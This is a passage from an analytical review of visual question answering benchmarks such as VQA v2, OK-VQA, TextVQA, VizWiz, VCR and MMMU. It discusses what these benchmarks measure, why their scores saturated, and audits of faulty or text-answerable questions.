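*OK-VQA* (Marino, Rastegari and colleagues, 2019) criticized the common datasets for consisting largely of questions such as "What color is the bowl?", which need little logic or outside knowledge. *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018) argued that vision systems could already name what was in a picture but struggled to infer what people intended or what would happen next. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj describe the field's history as a move from "what" questions to "why" and "how" questions.

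Marino and colleagues introduced a harder test, as did *From Recognition to Cognition*, which was a reason for both to stress how easy the old ones were. But the main evidence comes from the people who built the VQA dataset.

### How old must someone be to answer?

Agrawal and colleagues took 10,000 of their questions about photographs and asked ten crowd workers per question to pick the youngest age group that could answer it. The workers chose toddlers (3 to 4) 15.3% of the time, younger children (5 to 8) 39.7%, older children (9 to 12) 28.4%, teenagers 11.2% and adults 5.5%. So 55% of the ratings were for a child of eight or younger, and the average required age was 8.92. Based on the same ratings, Marino and colleagues estimated that people aged ten or under could answer more than 78% of the questions.

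The votes on common sense support the same conclusion. At least three of the ten workers thought common sense was necessary for 47.43% of the questions, but at least six thought so for only 18.14%.

These ratings are guesses about children, since nobody tested any. Agrawal and colleagues warn that the order of the question types means more than the ages. The ratings also measure what a person must have learned, which differs from how much reasoning a question takes. "What brand" questions have a higher average age (12.50) than "why" questions (11.18), probably because small children can't read logos or don't know the companies. The ratings therefore support step 2 of the argument better than its conclusion.

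Agrawal and colleagues also used the ratings to estimate that their best model performed as well as a child of 4.74 years. The comparison is loose, because the model's accuracy was 61.07% on questions rated suitable for toddlers and 47.83% on those rated suitable only for adults. A real four-year-old would presumably do much better on the toddler questions and much worse on the adult ones.

### Why the scoring favours short, obvious answers

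The table gives the ratings for some types of question, with the score of people who could see the photograph.

| Question begins | Share of questions (%) | Average age required | Workers who said it needs common sense (%) | People's score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What color" | 8.98 | 6.60 | 13.22 | 86.06 |
| "How many" | 10.28 | 7.67 | 15.93 | 86.32 |
| "Is there" | 3.60 | 8.25 | 19.88 | 96.43 |
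| "Is this" | 8.26 | 10.13 | 45.32 | 95.43 |
| "Where" | 2.90 | 9.54 | 36.51 | 43.56 |
| "Why" | 1.20 | 11.18 | 73.56 | 21.50 |

The "why" questions need the most common sense, but they are rare. They also have the lowest human score, because people word their explanations differently and most fail exact matching. A model that gave a better explanation than any annotator would probably score zero for the same reason.

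The rule disadvantages questions that call for an explanation, but it doesn't penalise knowledge or reasoning in themselves. Workers thought "is this" questions needed much more common sense than "is there" questions, yet people scored about 95% on both, because a yes/no answer is easy to agree on. "Can everyone at the table have the same number of slices?" would be easy to mark for the same reason.

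"Why" and "where" questions are also rare, so they have little effect on a model's overall score. Kabir and colleagues point out that getting every one of them right adds only 4.1%, while a 15% improvement on "is" and "are" questions adds more than 5%. This gives research groups that want to climb the leaderboard a reason to focus on yes/no questions.

The instruction to write questions that anyone looking at the picture could answer easily also kept things simple, and VQA v2 inherited those questions.

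### Adding outside knowledge

Marino and colleagues designed OK-VQA (Outside Knowledge VQA) so that the picture alone would not be enough to answer the questions. They used COCO photographs and the same "smart robot" idea, but told the question writers not to ask what was in the picture or how many of something there were. One photograph shows a teddy bear, with the question "Which American president is associated with the stuffed animal seen here?" The answer is Teddy Roosevelt, after whom the toy is named.

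OK-VQA started with 86,700 questions and kept 14,055. It dropped questions that needed no outside knowledge, cut some of those with common answers such as "winter", and removed any for which no two of the five annotators gave the same answer. Requiring agreement favours short factual answers.

The best model scored 27.84% at launch, and a model given only the question scored 14.93%. By comparison, the winner of the 2018 VQA challenge scored 72.41% on VQA v2. A larger image-recognition network helped only a little. One model scored 23.64% with a small network, 24.74% with a medium one and 26.41% with a large one. Marino and colleagues concluded that the difficulty lay in finding the right knowledge and reasoning with it, but looking up Wikipedia articles added only 1.4 points to that model's score.

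Later checks suggest that many OK-VQA questions need less knowledge than its makers intended. *Can Pre-trained Vision and Language Models Answer Visual Information-Seeking Questions?* (2023) reports a small study in which five adults sorted 500 of the training questions:

- They could answer 50.8% by looking at the picture.
- They could answer 20% without the picture.
- They needed a Google search for 29.2%.

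The study shows that 70.8% of the questions need only what an ordinary adult already knows, which is close to what the critics said about the VQA dataset. Those questions can still require outside knowledge, as when an adult names the president from the picture of the bear.

*Select, Substitute, Search* (2021) sorted the questions differently and found that only 18% required a model to identify an object and then reason from an outside source. Another 7% required only reading text in the picture, and 12% asked for opinion or speculation. The training set also contained 48.9% of the test answers, and existing systems had raised their scores by choosing only among the most frequent training answers.

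### Adding a step of reasoning

*A-OKVQA* (Schwenk, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2022) criticised its predecessor, OK-VQA, for relying on simple lookup, as in "what is the capital of this country?" Its own 24,903 questions are meant to require some thought as well as knowledge. In one of them, an old man is riding on a cart. The model should work out that people use that type of cart to avoid walking, so he probably has trouble walking.

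Schwenk and colleagues removed any question that an existing VQA model answered correctly, and had three other workers judge whether each remaining question needed knowledge and some thinking. This screening threw out 60% of the questions. The rest draw on varied knowledge, such as that a cart full of doughnuts is probably there to sell them, that muted colours suggest the 1950s, that hot dogs were invented in Austria, or that shaded places are cooler.

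Each question has four options for a multiple-choice version and ten free-form answers for an open-ended version. GPV-2, the best model given both the question and the picture, scored 53.7% on multiple choice and 40.7% on open-ended answers.

The multiple-choice result looks less impressive given that CLIP, a network that measures how well text matches an image, scored 53.94% in the same experiments without being given the question. It picked the option that best matched the picture. So a model could find the right option by recognition alone more than half the time, even though the test was designed to require more. This method needs options to choose from, and CLIP scored 2.29% on open answers.

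Schwenk and colleagues also gave GPV-2 a human-written explanation along with the question. Its open-answer score rose from 40.7% to 43.9% when they blanked out the answer in the explanation, and to 51.7% when they left it in. The relevant facts alone therefore helped only a little, which suggests that a lack of knowledge wasn't this model's main limitation. Mismatches in wording probably account for some of the remaining errors.

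Current models can fail on knowledge questions either in recognising the subject or in recalling facts about it. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, tested four openly available models on newer questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings, plants and animals. They first checked whether the model recognised the subject, by asking whether the image showed the correct subject and then whether it showed each of three wrong ones. If the model passed but had still got the original question wrong, they asked that question again with the subject's name included.

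A knowledge question also tests recognition. One model mistook the Mukden Palace in Shenyang for the Forbidden City in Beijing, so it named the wrong city. Another recognised a pale tussock moth but gave its origin as the east coast of North America instead of Europe and Asia. Vo and colleagues found both recognition errors and knowledge errors across all four models. Some models also gave the correct fact only when the question named the subject.

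### Reading text, and questions from blind people

Other tests added new visual skills. *Towards VQA Models That Can Read* (Singh, Natarajan and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextVQA, which has 45,336 questions about text in photographs. For example, one question asks "What does it say near the star on the tail of the plane?", and the answer is "jet".

Pythia, one of the best models on VQA v2, scored 68.71% on that benchmark but 13.04% on TextVQA. Adding a text reader raised its TextVQA score to 26.56%, while people scored 85.01%. A model given only the question scored 8.09%, since names on signs and packets are hard to guess. TextVQA mostly tests perception, because the hard part is reading the words in the picture. Some questions need a further step, such as working out from a scoreboard which team is winning.

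*VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents a dataset of about 31,000 real requests for help, collected through VizWiz, a phone app that let blind people take a photograph and ask a question about it aloud. One question was "Can you please tell me what the oven temperature is set to?" Many of the photographs are blurred, dark or badly framed, and the photographers could not check them. Annotators judged 28.63% of the questions unanswerable, including the one about the oven.

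Models trained on VQA v2 scored about 14% on VizWiz. Further training on VizWiz raised the best score to 47.5%, while people scored 75%. Much of the improvement came from learning when to answer "unanswerable". The best model scored 77.6% on the 34.6% of questions whose expected answer was "unanswerable" or similar, which contributed about 27 points, more than half of its total score. On answerable questions whose answers were neither yes/no nor a number, it scored 29.4%.

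A model that can tell when a photograph doesn't contain the answer is useful to a blind user, who might otherwise trust a wrong reading of a medicine label. The VQA dataset hardly tests this ability, because the people who wrote its questions could see the photographs and asked about what was in them.

### Choosing an answer and a reason

*From Recognition to Cognition* introduced VCR (Visual Commonsense Reasoning), which handles "why" questions by making every question multiple choice. Of its 290,000 questions about film stills, 38% ask for an explanation. One still shows four people in a diner, and the question is why person 4 is pointing at person 1. The correct answer is that person 4 is telling the server that person 1 ordered the pancakes.

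The model chooses one of four answers. If it is right, it then chooses one of four reasons for that answer, and it gets credit for the question only if both choices are correct. Random guessing would score 25% on answers and 6.25% on the pair.

The wrong options are the correct answers to other questions. Each answer appears once as the right option and three times as a wrong one, so a model can't learn to spot answers that merely sound right. To choose wrong options for question i, a program gives every other answer j a weight:

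W(i, j) = log P_rel(q_i, r_j) + λ log(1 − P_sim(r_i, r_j))

P_rel is a language model's estimate of how relevant answer r_j is to question q_i, and P_sim is an estimate of how similar r_j is to the correct answer r_i. The program matches questions with answers to maximise the total weight, which favours options that fit the question but mean something different from the right answer. λ sets the balance between relevance and dissimilarity, and the makers adjusted it so that people still scored above 90%.

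The best model, R2C, scored 65.1% on answers and 44.0% on answers and reasons together, against 91.0% and 85.0% for people. Models designed for VQA scored at most 17.2% on both together. But BERT, a language model that saw only the text, scored 53.9% on answers and 35.0% on both. Its text included the names of the objects the question referred to, which gave it a little information about the scene.

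In VCR, picking the reason for a correct answer was supposed to show reasoning, but it depended on the picture less than picking the answer did. BERT, which saw only the text, picked the right reason 64.5% of the time, and R2C, which also saw the picture, did so 67.3% of the time. The text of a reason often matches the text of an answer, whatever the picture shows, so picking the right reason is weak evidence that a model arrived at its answer that way.

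### Launch scores and later results

Scores are in per cent. The image-free scores are the best by models given only text, and the last two columns are for models and people who also had the picture.

| Test | Image-free | Best model at launch | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA | 14.93 | 27.84 | – |
| A-OKVQA, open answers | 11.49 | 40.7 | – |
| A-OKVQA, multiple choice | 38.58 | 53.7 | – |
| TextVQA | 8.09 | 26.56 | 85.01 |
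| VizWiz | – | 47.5 | 75 |
| VCR, answer | 53.9 | 65.1 | 91.0 |
| VCR, answer and reason | 35.0 | 44.0 | 85.0 |

OK-VQA and TextVQA are now much easier, even for small models. *Sample-Efficient Generative Conformal Prediction* (Zheng and Zhu, 2026) drew 24 answers per question from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters. At least one answer was acceptable for about 88% of TextVQA questions and 85% of OK-VQA questions. These are not accuracy scores, because the model had 24 tries and an OK-VQA answer counted if a single annotator had given it, while TextVQA required three. In 2019, a system that always picked the best answer from 8,000 common answers and the words found by Singh and colleagues' text reader would have scored only 67.56% on TextVQA.

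The textbook *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) described models as closing the gap on VCR but still far from solving it, though that assessment predates today's models. Researchers also still use the other four tests. For example, *Analyzing Diffusion and Autoregressive Vision Language Models in Multimodal Embedding Space* (2026) includes all four in its evaluation.

### Where the argument goes too far

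The argument fits the VQA dataset fairly well, but not CLEVR or GQA. One CLEVR question is "Are there an equal number of large things and metal spheres?" A model has to count the large things, count the metal spheres, and compare the totals. Knowing facts about the world doesn't help. Schwenk and colleagues accept that CLEVR requires several steps of reasoning, but object that its plain pictures and questions let models overfit and reach nearly 100%. CLEVR does require reasoning, but of a kind that a short program can carry out when given a description of what is in the picture.

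Another reply is that recognition was hard when the tests were new. The models of 2015 fell far short of the imaginary robot that the question writers were trying to stump. The average age needed to answer the questions, nine, reflects how much a person needs to know, not how hard the questions are for a machine. Children learn to see so early that adults tend to underrate the skill. Step 3 of the argument, that a model can score well by recognition and common facts, was true, but no model could do this yet.

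This reply defends the tests as measures of progress in vision, but it doesn't support the claim by Agrawal and colleagues that their questions typically require "complex reasoning". Their own ratings also do little to support that claim.

Perception is also worth measuring for its own sake. The most common question in VizWiz is a simple one, "What is this?", asked by people who needed the answer. Singh and colleagues cite an earlier study in which up to 21% of the questions from VizWiz users involved reading text, such as the value of a banknote. For these users, a model that always recognises a tin of soup is more useful than one that can reason about soup but sometimes misreads the label. Marino and colleagues call counting apples and naming colours "perfectly reasonable tasks" for visual recognition, and object only to treating them as tests of reasoning.

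## Why did scores stop distinguishing between models?

The best score on VQA v2 rose from about 70% in 2017 to 86.5% in 2024, almost six points above the human reference score of about 81%. By then, the scores were a poor guide to which model was better. The last record scores differed by less than half a point, and some small models outscored much larger ones that people preferred. GQA has a similar problem, and the best CLEVR scores had passed 99% by 2018.

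### VQA v2 scores from 2017 to 2024

VQA's *Visual Question Answering Workshop* (2021) lists five editions of the organisers' yearly challenge that used VQA v2, from 2017 to 2021. The 2017 winners, who described their model in *Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering* (2017), scored just over 70% but still called VQA "a largely unsolved problem". They thought accuracy on balanced pairs, which requires a model to answer the same question correctly for both photographs, was a better measure of progress, and they called their own result on it "far less impressive".

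Better image features and careful tuning brought the next gains. The *Beyond Bilinear* (2017) system tied for second place in 2017. After switching to image features from a rival system, it led the leaderboard by March 2018 with 70.92%, using eight models combined. The previous best, 70.34%, had combined up to 30. *Pythia v0.1* (Jiang, Natarajan and colleagues, 2018) raised one model from 65.67% to 70.24% by adjusting its design, learning rate, image features and training data. Combining a varied set of such models gave 72.27% and won the 2018 challenge.

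*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* gives 76.4% for the winner of the 2020 VQA Challenge, 1.1 points above the best of 2019, and 80.8% for people. In June 2021, Sheng, Singh and colleagues wrote in *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* that scores had started to level off near human agreement. That month, Alibaba's AliceMind team won the challenge. The news site Neurohive, in *Computer vision algorithms have surpassed humans in pattern recognition*, reports its score as 81.26%, against 80.83% for people.

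Scores on VQA v2 levelled off only temporarily. Later models learned from huge collections of images and text before training on VQA v2, and their scores rose another five points. *PaLI-3 Vision Language Models* (2023) lists several of these models, and *Molmo and PixMo* (2024) reports what appears to be the last record.

| Year | System | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Challenge winner, up to 30 models combined | 70.34 |
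| 2018 | Pythia, challenge winner | 72.27 |
| 2019 | Challenge winner | 75.3 |
| 2020 | Challenge winner | 76.4 |
| 2021 | AliceMind, challenge winner | 81.26 |
| 2022 | PaLI-17B | 84.3 |
| 2023 | PaLI-X | 86.1 |
| 2024 | Molmo-72B | 86.5 |

The Molmo score is from test-dev and the two PaLI scores are from test-standard. This hardly matters, since *PaLI-3 Vision Language Models* gives both scores for three models, and each model's two scores differ by at most 0.2 points.

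A model can beat the human score by learning which word most annotators would choose, as in the wall colour example, so beating it means less than it seems to. Human scores also depend on how researchers test people. *HumanVQA* found that 52 of 101 papers introducing VQA benchmarks gave no human score, and that only one stated a time limit. In its own experiment, 13 of 20 models beat people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds, but only six beat people who read the question first and then looked for as long as they liked.

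### Who still uses the benchmarks

Some laboratories still report VQA v2 scores. *Molmo2*, a model report from January 2026, lists 86.5% for Molmo-72B, 79.7% for GPT-5 and 72.1% for GPT-5 mini. GQA and CLEVR seem to have largely disappeared from such comparisons. Neither was among the 11 benchmarks that the Molmo developers used in 2024, and none of the three is among the 18 "widely used" benchmarks that Yuan and colleagues audited in 2026.

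Researchers still use them for experiments in which the top score doesn't matter:

- Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, blocked image information in different parts of a network to see where the model uses it. They took 2,000 questions each from VQA v2, GQA and four other tests, and compared each damaged model with its undamaged self.
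- Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MCD*, taught small models to imitate how larger ones use worked examples in a prompt. They drew some of their training material from GQA and tested on VQA v2 and six other benchmarks.
- *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used VQA v2 to study how compressed models fail when images are corrupted.

CLEVR survives mainly through its software, which researchers use to generate new scenes, and through work on neural-symbolic models.

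### Most questions are easy for every model

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions. Every model solves the same 700, 100 have wrong answer keys, and only the remaining 200 separate strong models from weak ones. Model A solves 50% of those 200, and model B solves 80%.

| Questions | Number | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by every model | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Wrong answer key | 100 | 0 | 0 |
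| Separate the models | 200 | 100 | 160 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 860 (86%) |

Only 200 of the 1,000 questions distinguish between models, so a 30-point difference in accuracy on those questions becomes a six-point difference in overall score. The highest possible score is 90%.

Two strong models are even harder to tell apart. If they solve 75% and 80% of the 200, they score 85% and 86%, a difference of ten questions. If their errors were independent, chance would typically shift that difference by about eight questions, so a researcher couldn't be confident that the second model was better.

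VQA v2 has 214,354 validation questions, so the sampling error on a score of 86% is below 0.1 points. A gap of 0.4 points between two models would therefore probably reappear on similar questions. But the gap could come from one model having learned slightly better how annotators phrase their answers, which has little to do with vision.

A comparison of a small and a larger model suggests that the easy group is big, though nobody has sorted VQA v2 into these three groups. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* tested two models on 2,000 VQA v2 questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with about 7 billion parameters, scored only 7.8 points higher than SmolVLM2-500M, with about 500 million. The models also differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of size.

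Scores on GQA are also close together. *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* (2025) converted questions from GQA and other datasets to multiple choice and tested 11 models. Qwen2-VL-2B, with about 2 billion parameters, scored 83.9% on GQA, and GPT-4o scored 84.4%. On questions about tables, they scored 61.5% and 76.4%. Qwen2-VL-2B came tenth of 11 overall, but on GQA it beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet (81.9%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (79.0%).

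### Finding the questions that separate models

A common measure of item discrimination is the point-biserial correlation, the ordinary correlation between a right-or-wrong result on one question and the score on the whole test:

r = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(p(1 − p))

M₁ is the average total score of the models that got the question right, and M₀ is the average for those that got it wrong. s is the standard deviation of all the total scores, and p is the share of models that got the question right. The result lies between −1 and 1.

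Suppose five models have total scores of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, so that s is about 14.1. Here are five invented questions:

| Question | Models that got it right | M₁ | M₀ | p | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a person in the picture? | All five | 70 | – | 1 | Undefined |
| How many cups are on the table? | 60, 70, 80, 90 | 75 | 50 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| What does the smaller sign say? | 80, 90 | 85 | 60 | 0.4 | 0.87 |
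| Is the man in the distance smiling? | 50, 90 | 70 | 70 | 0.4 | 0 |
| What colour is the door? | 50, 60 | 55 | 80 | 0.4 | −0.87 |

The question about a person doesn't affect the ranking because every model gets it right. The question about the sign separates the two strongest models from the rest. The man's face may be too blurred for anyone to read, so the models are probably guessing. A strongly negative value, as for the door, often points to a wrong answer key, because weaker models get credit for making the same mistake as the key while stronger models are marked wrong for the correct answer.

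Joshi and colleagues selected questions for DatBench by item discrimination, which measures how closely success on a question tracks a model's total score. This widens the range of scores, but if the total partly rewards short answers in the annotators' style, the selected questions will tend to reward them too. Item discrimination also depends on which models researchers include, since a question that separates five weak models may be too easy to separate five strong ones.

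### Disagreement and wrong answer keys

The ceiling on VQA v2 is roughly 93%, probably mostly because annotators disagree, so Molmo-72B's 86.5% is only about six points below it.

Disagreement among annotators lowers scores on VQA v2 more than wrong answer keys do, since the DatBench audit removed only 0.7% of VQA v2's questions as faulty. Wrong keys matter more on GQA, where Luo and colleagues found that 6.7% were wrong.

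Some of the disagreement comes from loosely worded questions. Sheng and colleagues collected new questions about COCO photographs and had other workers reject any that couldn't be answered from the picture. People scored 91.18% on the new test questions, compared with 80.78% on VQA v2, although both used ten answers per question. Sheng and colleagues suggest their questions may be more specific, but also mention differences in how they collected the answers.

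Small labeling errors matter most when models' scores are close. Yuan and colleagues cite an earlier study that found wrong labels in an average of 3.3% of the questions in ten major benchmarks, enough to change how the models rank. The last two records on VQA v2 are 0.4 points apart.

### Learning the annotators' habits

Most of the models in the table of records trained on VQA v2's own training questions. This improved their ability to interpret images, but it also taught them the annotators' habits, such as writing "2" instead of "two cats" and "white" instead of "off-white". General models without this training can be more capable and still score lower. *From Image to Language* (2023), a survey, found that the best systems reached about 84% after training on the benchmark and did far worse without it.

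*Molmo and PixMo* shows how much this can distort a ranking. It ranks 27 models by the preferences of about 870 people, who compared the models' answers to 15,000 varied prompts.

| Model | VQA v2 score (%) | Place in people's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo-72B | 86.5 | 2 |
| Cambrian-1-34B | 83.8 | 24 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 80.0 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 78.7 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.7 | 4 |

LLaVA-1.5-13B, an open model from 2023, beat both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on VQA v2, although people strongly preferred the other two. Across all 27 models, the Spearman rank correlation between VQA v2 scores and people's preferences is about 0.24, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and about 0 means they are unrelated. For MMMU, the college-level test, the correlation is about 0.62.

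People's preferences also depend on tone, length and helpfulness, so they don't measure vision alone. But that applies equally to the comparison with MMMU, and VQA v2 scores still match people's preferences much less closely than MMMU scores do.

The Molmo developers also trained one version of their 7-billion-parameter model only on existing academic datasets and another on those plus their own new data. The first averaged 72.5% on the 11 benchmarks and the second 76.9%. When people compared the two models' answers, however, they preferred the first only 17% of the time. Training on academic datasets alone had produced a model that did fairly well on benchmarks but wasn't very good at answering people's questions.

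When Molmo's developers test it on VQA v2, they add a short tag naming the dataset to the prompt. The model learned in training that this tag calls for the short answers VQA v2 expects. This is a sensible way to avoid losing points for long answers, but models without such a tag don't get the same help.

### Correct answers in other words

Exact matching has a similar effect, even on models that have never seen the benchmark. *Molmo2* lists 85.6% for Molmo-7B-D, a small model from 2024, and 79.7% for GPT-5. The small model is unlikely to be better at recognising what is in ordinary photographs. GPT-5 probably loses points for answers that are correct but longer or worded differently. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues found this problem when people judged earlier models' answers.

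Scores also depend on how researchers run the test. *Molmo and PixMo* warns that a model's results can vary by 10% with evaluation details, and that laboratories often don't publish their prompts or how they process the data. A 10% change would exceed the rise in the best VQA v2 score from 2021 to 2024.

A more lenient marking rule would remove some of these errors but make old scores hard to compare with new ones, so laboratories have a reason to keep a rule they know is flawed.

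### Test questions in the training data

COCO's photographs and the training and validation answers for VQA v2 have been public for years, so the web data used to train current models may well include some of them. If all the leading models have been trained on the same questions, their scores rise together and the differences between them shrink.

It is unclear how much leakage has raised VQA v2 scores. The answers for test-dev and test-standard are still private, which limits direct copying. The risk is greater for results on the validation set, such as those in the DatBench audit. Leakage can't explain the results of 2017 and 2018, when models learned almost entirely from the benchmark's own training questions and a few related datasets.

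Renewing the questions would have reduced the problem. In 2016, Zitnick and colleagues planned to add new questions and images as some types became too easy. But the latest release on the VQA website is from April 2017.

### An audit of 18 newer benchmarks

In June 2026, Yuan and colleagues looked for saturated and faulty questions in the benchmarks that had largely replaced VQA v2 and GQA. They collected 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks covering mathematics, expert knowledge, logic, diagrams, spatial understanding, perception and medicine. They removed unsuitable questions in three steps and called the remainder MMGist.

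The first step removed questions that models could answer without the image. Five models each answered every question eight times from the text alone. Yuan and colleagues dropped a yes/no question if the models' average accuracy was above 80%, and any other question if it was above 50%. Averaging makes this rule much less sensitive to lucky guesses than DatBench's, but it still removed 9,465 questions, or 40.7%. The models had answered 66.7% of the AI2D questions without seeing a diagram.

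The second step removed saturated questions. Twelve models from five companies each answered every question eight times with the image. Average accuracy was above 90% on 49.7% of the original questions. The first step had already removed many of these, and the second removed another 4,954. CountBench, which tests counting objects, lost 74.1% of its remaining questions, while ZeroBench, which was designed to be extremely hard, lost none.

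About 11,560 of the original questions were saturated, and only 4,954 of them were left after the first step. Models could often answer the other 6,600 or so (57%) from the text alone, which suggests that many questions were easy for reasons that had little to do with the models' vision.

The third step looked for questions that were hard only because they were faulty. All 12 models failed 695 of the original questions, and people confirmed that 27.8% of those, about 193, were defective. The full check applied five rules to every question left after the second step and flagged 5,477, for example because no model solved them or because most answers matched each other but not the answer key. Five models then judged each flagged question twice, seeing each other's verdicts before the second round, and human experts reviewed those that at least three models had marked as faulty. This removed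 1,569 questions.

| Stage | Questions removed | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Original pool | – | 23,250 |
| Answerable without the image | 9,465 | 13,785 |
| Saturated | 4,954 | 8,831 |
| Faulty or ambiguous | 1,569 | 7,262 |

Yuan and colleagues ran 27 models on both the original pool and the final 7,262 questions. The average score fell by 20.3 points, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, went from 77.3% to 65.2%. The order of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98 and the same top three. Only two models moved by more than two places: GPT-5 dropped from fifth to eighth, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 18th to 22nd.

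MMGist gives nearly the same ranking with 69% fewer questions. This saves a lot of computing time, since running one model, Qwen3.5-27B, on all 18 benchmarks took 775 GPU-hours. The result also means that the unsuitable questions had little effect on the ranking and mostly raised every model's score.

Yuan and colleagues report that MMGist separates models 78% better than the original pool. Their measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the scores divided by their average, which rose from 0.15 to 0.28. Most of that increase comes from a drop in the average score. The standard deviation grew by only about a fifth, from roughly 9.6 to 11.5 points, as did the gap between the top five and bottom five models, from 26.9 to 32.3 points.

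The selection will also go out of date. Yuan and colleagues point out that it depends on the 12 models they used, and that stronger models may saturate some of the remaining questions. They recommend repeating the process with newer models.

### Is seeing solved, or were the questions easy?

VQA v2 mostly tests perception, so its scores may have saturated because models can now recognize what is in an image. Another possible explanation is that people who write questions about ordinary photographs tend to ask about the most obvious things in them, such as how many cats there are or what colour the bus is.

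Sheng and colleagues tested this by keeping the photographs and changing the questions. Crowd workers wrote questions about COCO images, had a version of the model that won the 2020 challenge answer them, and tried to find ones it would get wrong. Other workers checked that the model's answer was wrong and that the question could be answered from the picture. The resulting dataset, AdVQA, has 28,522 questions. One asks how many cartoon drawings are on a cat's tie, and another asks for the brand of a television.

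Models that had scored between 58% and 74% on VQA v2 scored between 25% and 34% on AdVQA, while people scored 91.18%. The best model on AdVQA could read text in images. On yes/no questions, most of the models did worse than a program that always answers "no".

The drop overstates the models' weakness, because AdVQA contains only questions that one model had already failed. Of the 75,669 questions the workers tried, 37.69% were valid and got a wrong answer from that model. Part of the difficulty was specific to that copy of the model, which scored 10.33% on AdVQA, while a separately trained copy of the same design scored 26.64%. Still, the workers found tens of thousands of valid questions about COCO images that the models of 2021 couldn't answer, so scores on VQA v2 were levelling off well before models could recognize everything in its photographs.

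Newer perception tests give mixed results. *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026) tests models on visual illusions and anomalies. People scored 93.30% overall and at least 85% in each of the six categories. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, scored 60.20% overall, and its category scores ranged from 22% to 92%. A perception test can therefore be nearly saturated in some categories and far from saturated in others.

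The results in *HumanVQA* look more favourable to the models, but they are weak evidence that the models can see what people see. People who could study the image answered 518 of its questions correctly, and only two of these were missed by nine or more of the 11 strongest models. But the study had reduced every question to two options, so if all 11 models had guessed at random, about 17 of the 518 would have been missed by nine or more. Individual models also missed as many as 353 questions that people had answered correctly, spread across many kinds of question.

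## What did exam-style reasoning tests change, and have they lasted?

From 2022, several research groups took harder questions from textbooks and exams instead of having people write them about everyday photographs. An exam question normally has one agreed answer, so these tests avoid most of the disagreement between annotators that limits scores on VQA v2. The tests separated stronger models from weaker ones well for about two years. By September 2026, the top score on MMMU-Pro, an exam test deliberately made harder, had passed 90%, even though an audit in January 2026 had rejected almost a quarter of its questions as faulty.

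### From school questions to college questions

ScienceQA (2022) takes multiple-choice questions from textbooks, mostly at elementary and middle-school level. MathVista (2023) covers only mathematics, including geometry problems, charts and textbook figures.

ScienceQA did not stay hard for long. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) reports that CogVLM, an openly available model, scored 92% on ScienceQA's questions with pictures and 85% on VQA v2. On MMMU's own validation questions, CogVLM scored 32.1%, compared with 22.1% for random guessing.

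MMMU (Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding and Reasoning) has 11,550 college-level questions in 30 subjects, from music and marketing to clinical medicine and electronics. Yue and colleagues argued that benchmarks such as VQA and GQA mostly test everyday knowledge and common sense, and that ScienceQA was broad enough but not deep enough. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj compare MMMU to a qualifying exam. Yue and colleagues hoped to track progress towards AI that matches highly skilled adults, but warned that a high score would not prove a model had reached that level.

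About 50 college students collected some 13,000 questions from exams, quizzes, textbooks and websites. The questions covered only subjects in which pictures carry useful information, which ruled out law and linguistics. Because models might have read the source material, the students were told to prefer questions whose answers were not printed alongside them. The team then removed duplicates, along with about a tenth of the questions for being too easy.

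The pictures fall into 30 types, including diagrams, tables, chemical structures, sheet music, medical scans, paintings and cartoons. About 94% of the questions are multiple choice, usually with four options.

One electronics question shows a circuit and asks for a voltage across its transistor. The model has to do three things:

- Read four values off the drawing: two supply voltages (5 V and 10 V) and two resistors (4 and 5 kilo-ohms).
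- Know how current flows through this kind of circuit.
- Calculate the current, 5 V / 4 kΩ = 1.25 mA, and then the voltage, 10 V − 1.25 mA × 5 kΩ = 3.75 V.

Nothing in the VQA dataset resembles this.

### Scores at launch

The table shows accuracy on the 900 validation questions, in per cent.

| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.1 |
| GPT-4, without the pictures | 34.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 36.4 |
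| GPT-4V | 56.8 |
| Gemini Ultra | 59.4 |
| Students, worst to best | 76.2 to 88.6 |

LLaVA-1.5, which was given the images, scored barely higher than GPT-4 did without them. The human range comes from 90 college seniors, who each answered 30 questions in their own subject and could consult textbooks but not the internet.

Some of the test's questions were so hard that they barely separated strong models from weaker ones. GPT-4V beat LLaVA-1.5 by about 35 points on the questions rated easy (76.1% to 41.3%), but by less than five on those rated hard (31.2% to 26.7%), which made up about a quarter of the test.

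Yue and colleagues had experts examine 150 of GPT-4V's errors. Although the test was meant to stretch reasoning, they most often blamed misreading the picture (35%), followed by missing knowledge (29%) and faulty reasoning (26%). The rest were misread questions, refusals, faulty answer keys and answers that the scoring program parsed incorrectly.

But the boundaries between the categories are loose. In one case, GPT-4V detected the double circles in a computer science diagram but didn't recognize that they mark an "accept state". Yue and colleagues counted this as missing knowledge, although an expert would probably say the model had misread the diagram. In a clearer perception error, the model reasoned correctly about a set of cartoons showing oxygen masks on a plane but gave the number of the wrong cartoon.

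### Answering exam questions without the pictures

Text-only GPT-4 scored 13 points above chance at launch, and later models guessed better. *MMEVALPRO* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with and without the pictures on about 2,100 multiple-choice questions from MMMU, ScienceQA and MathVista. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

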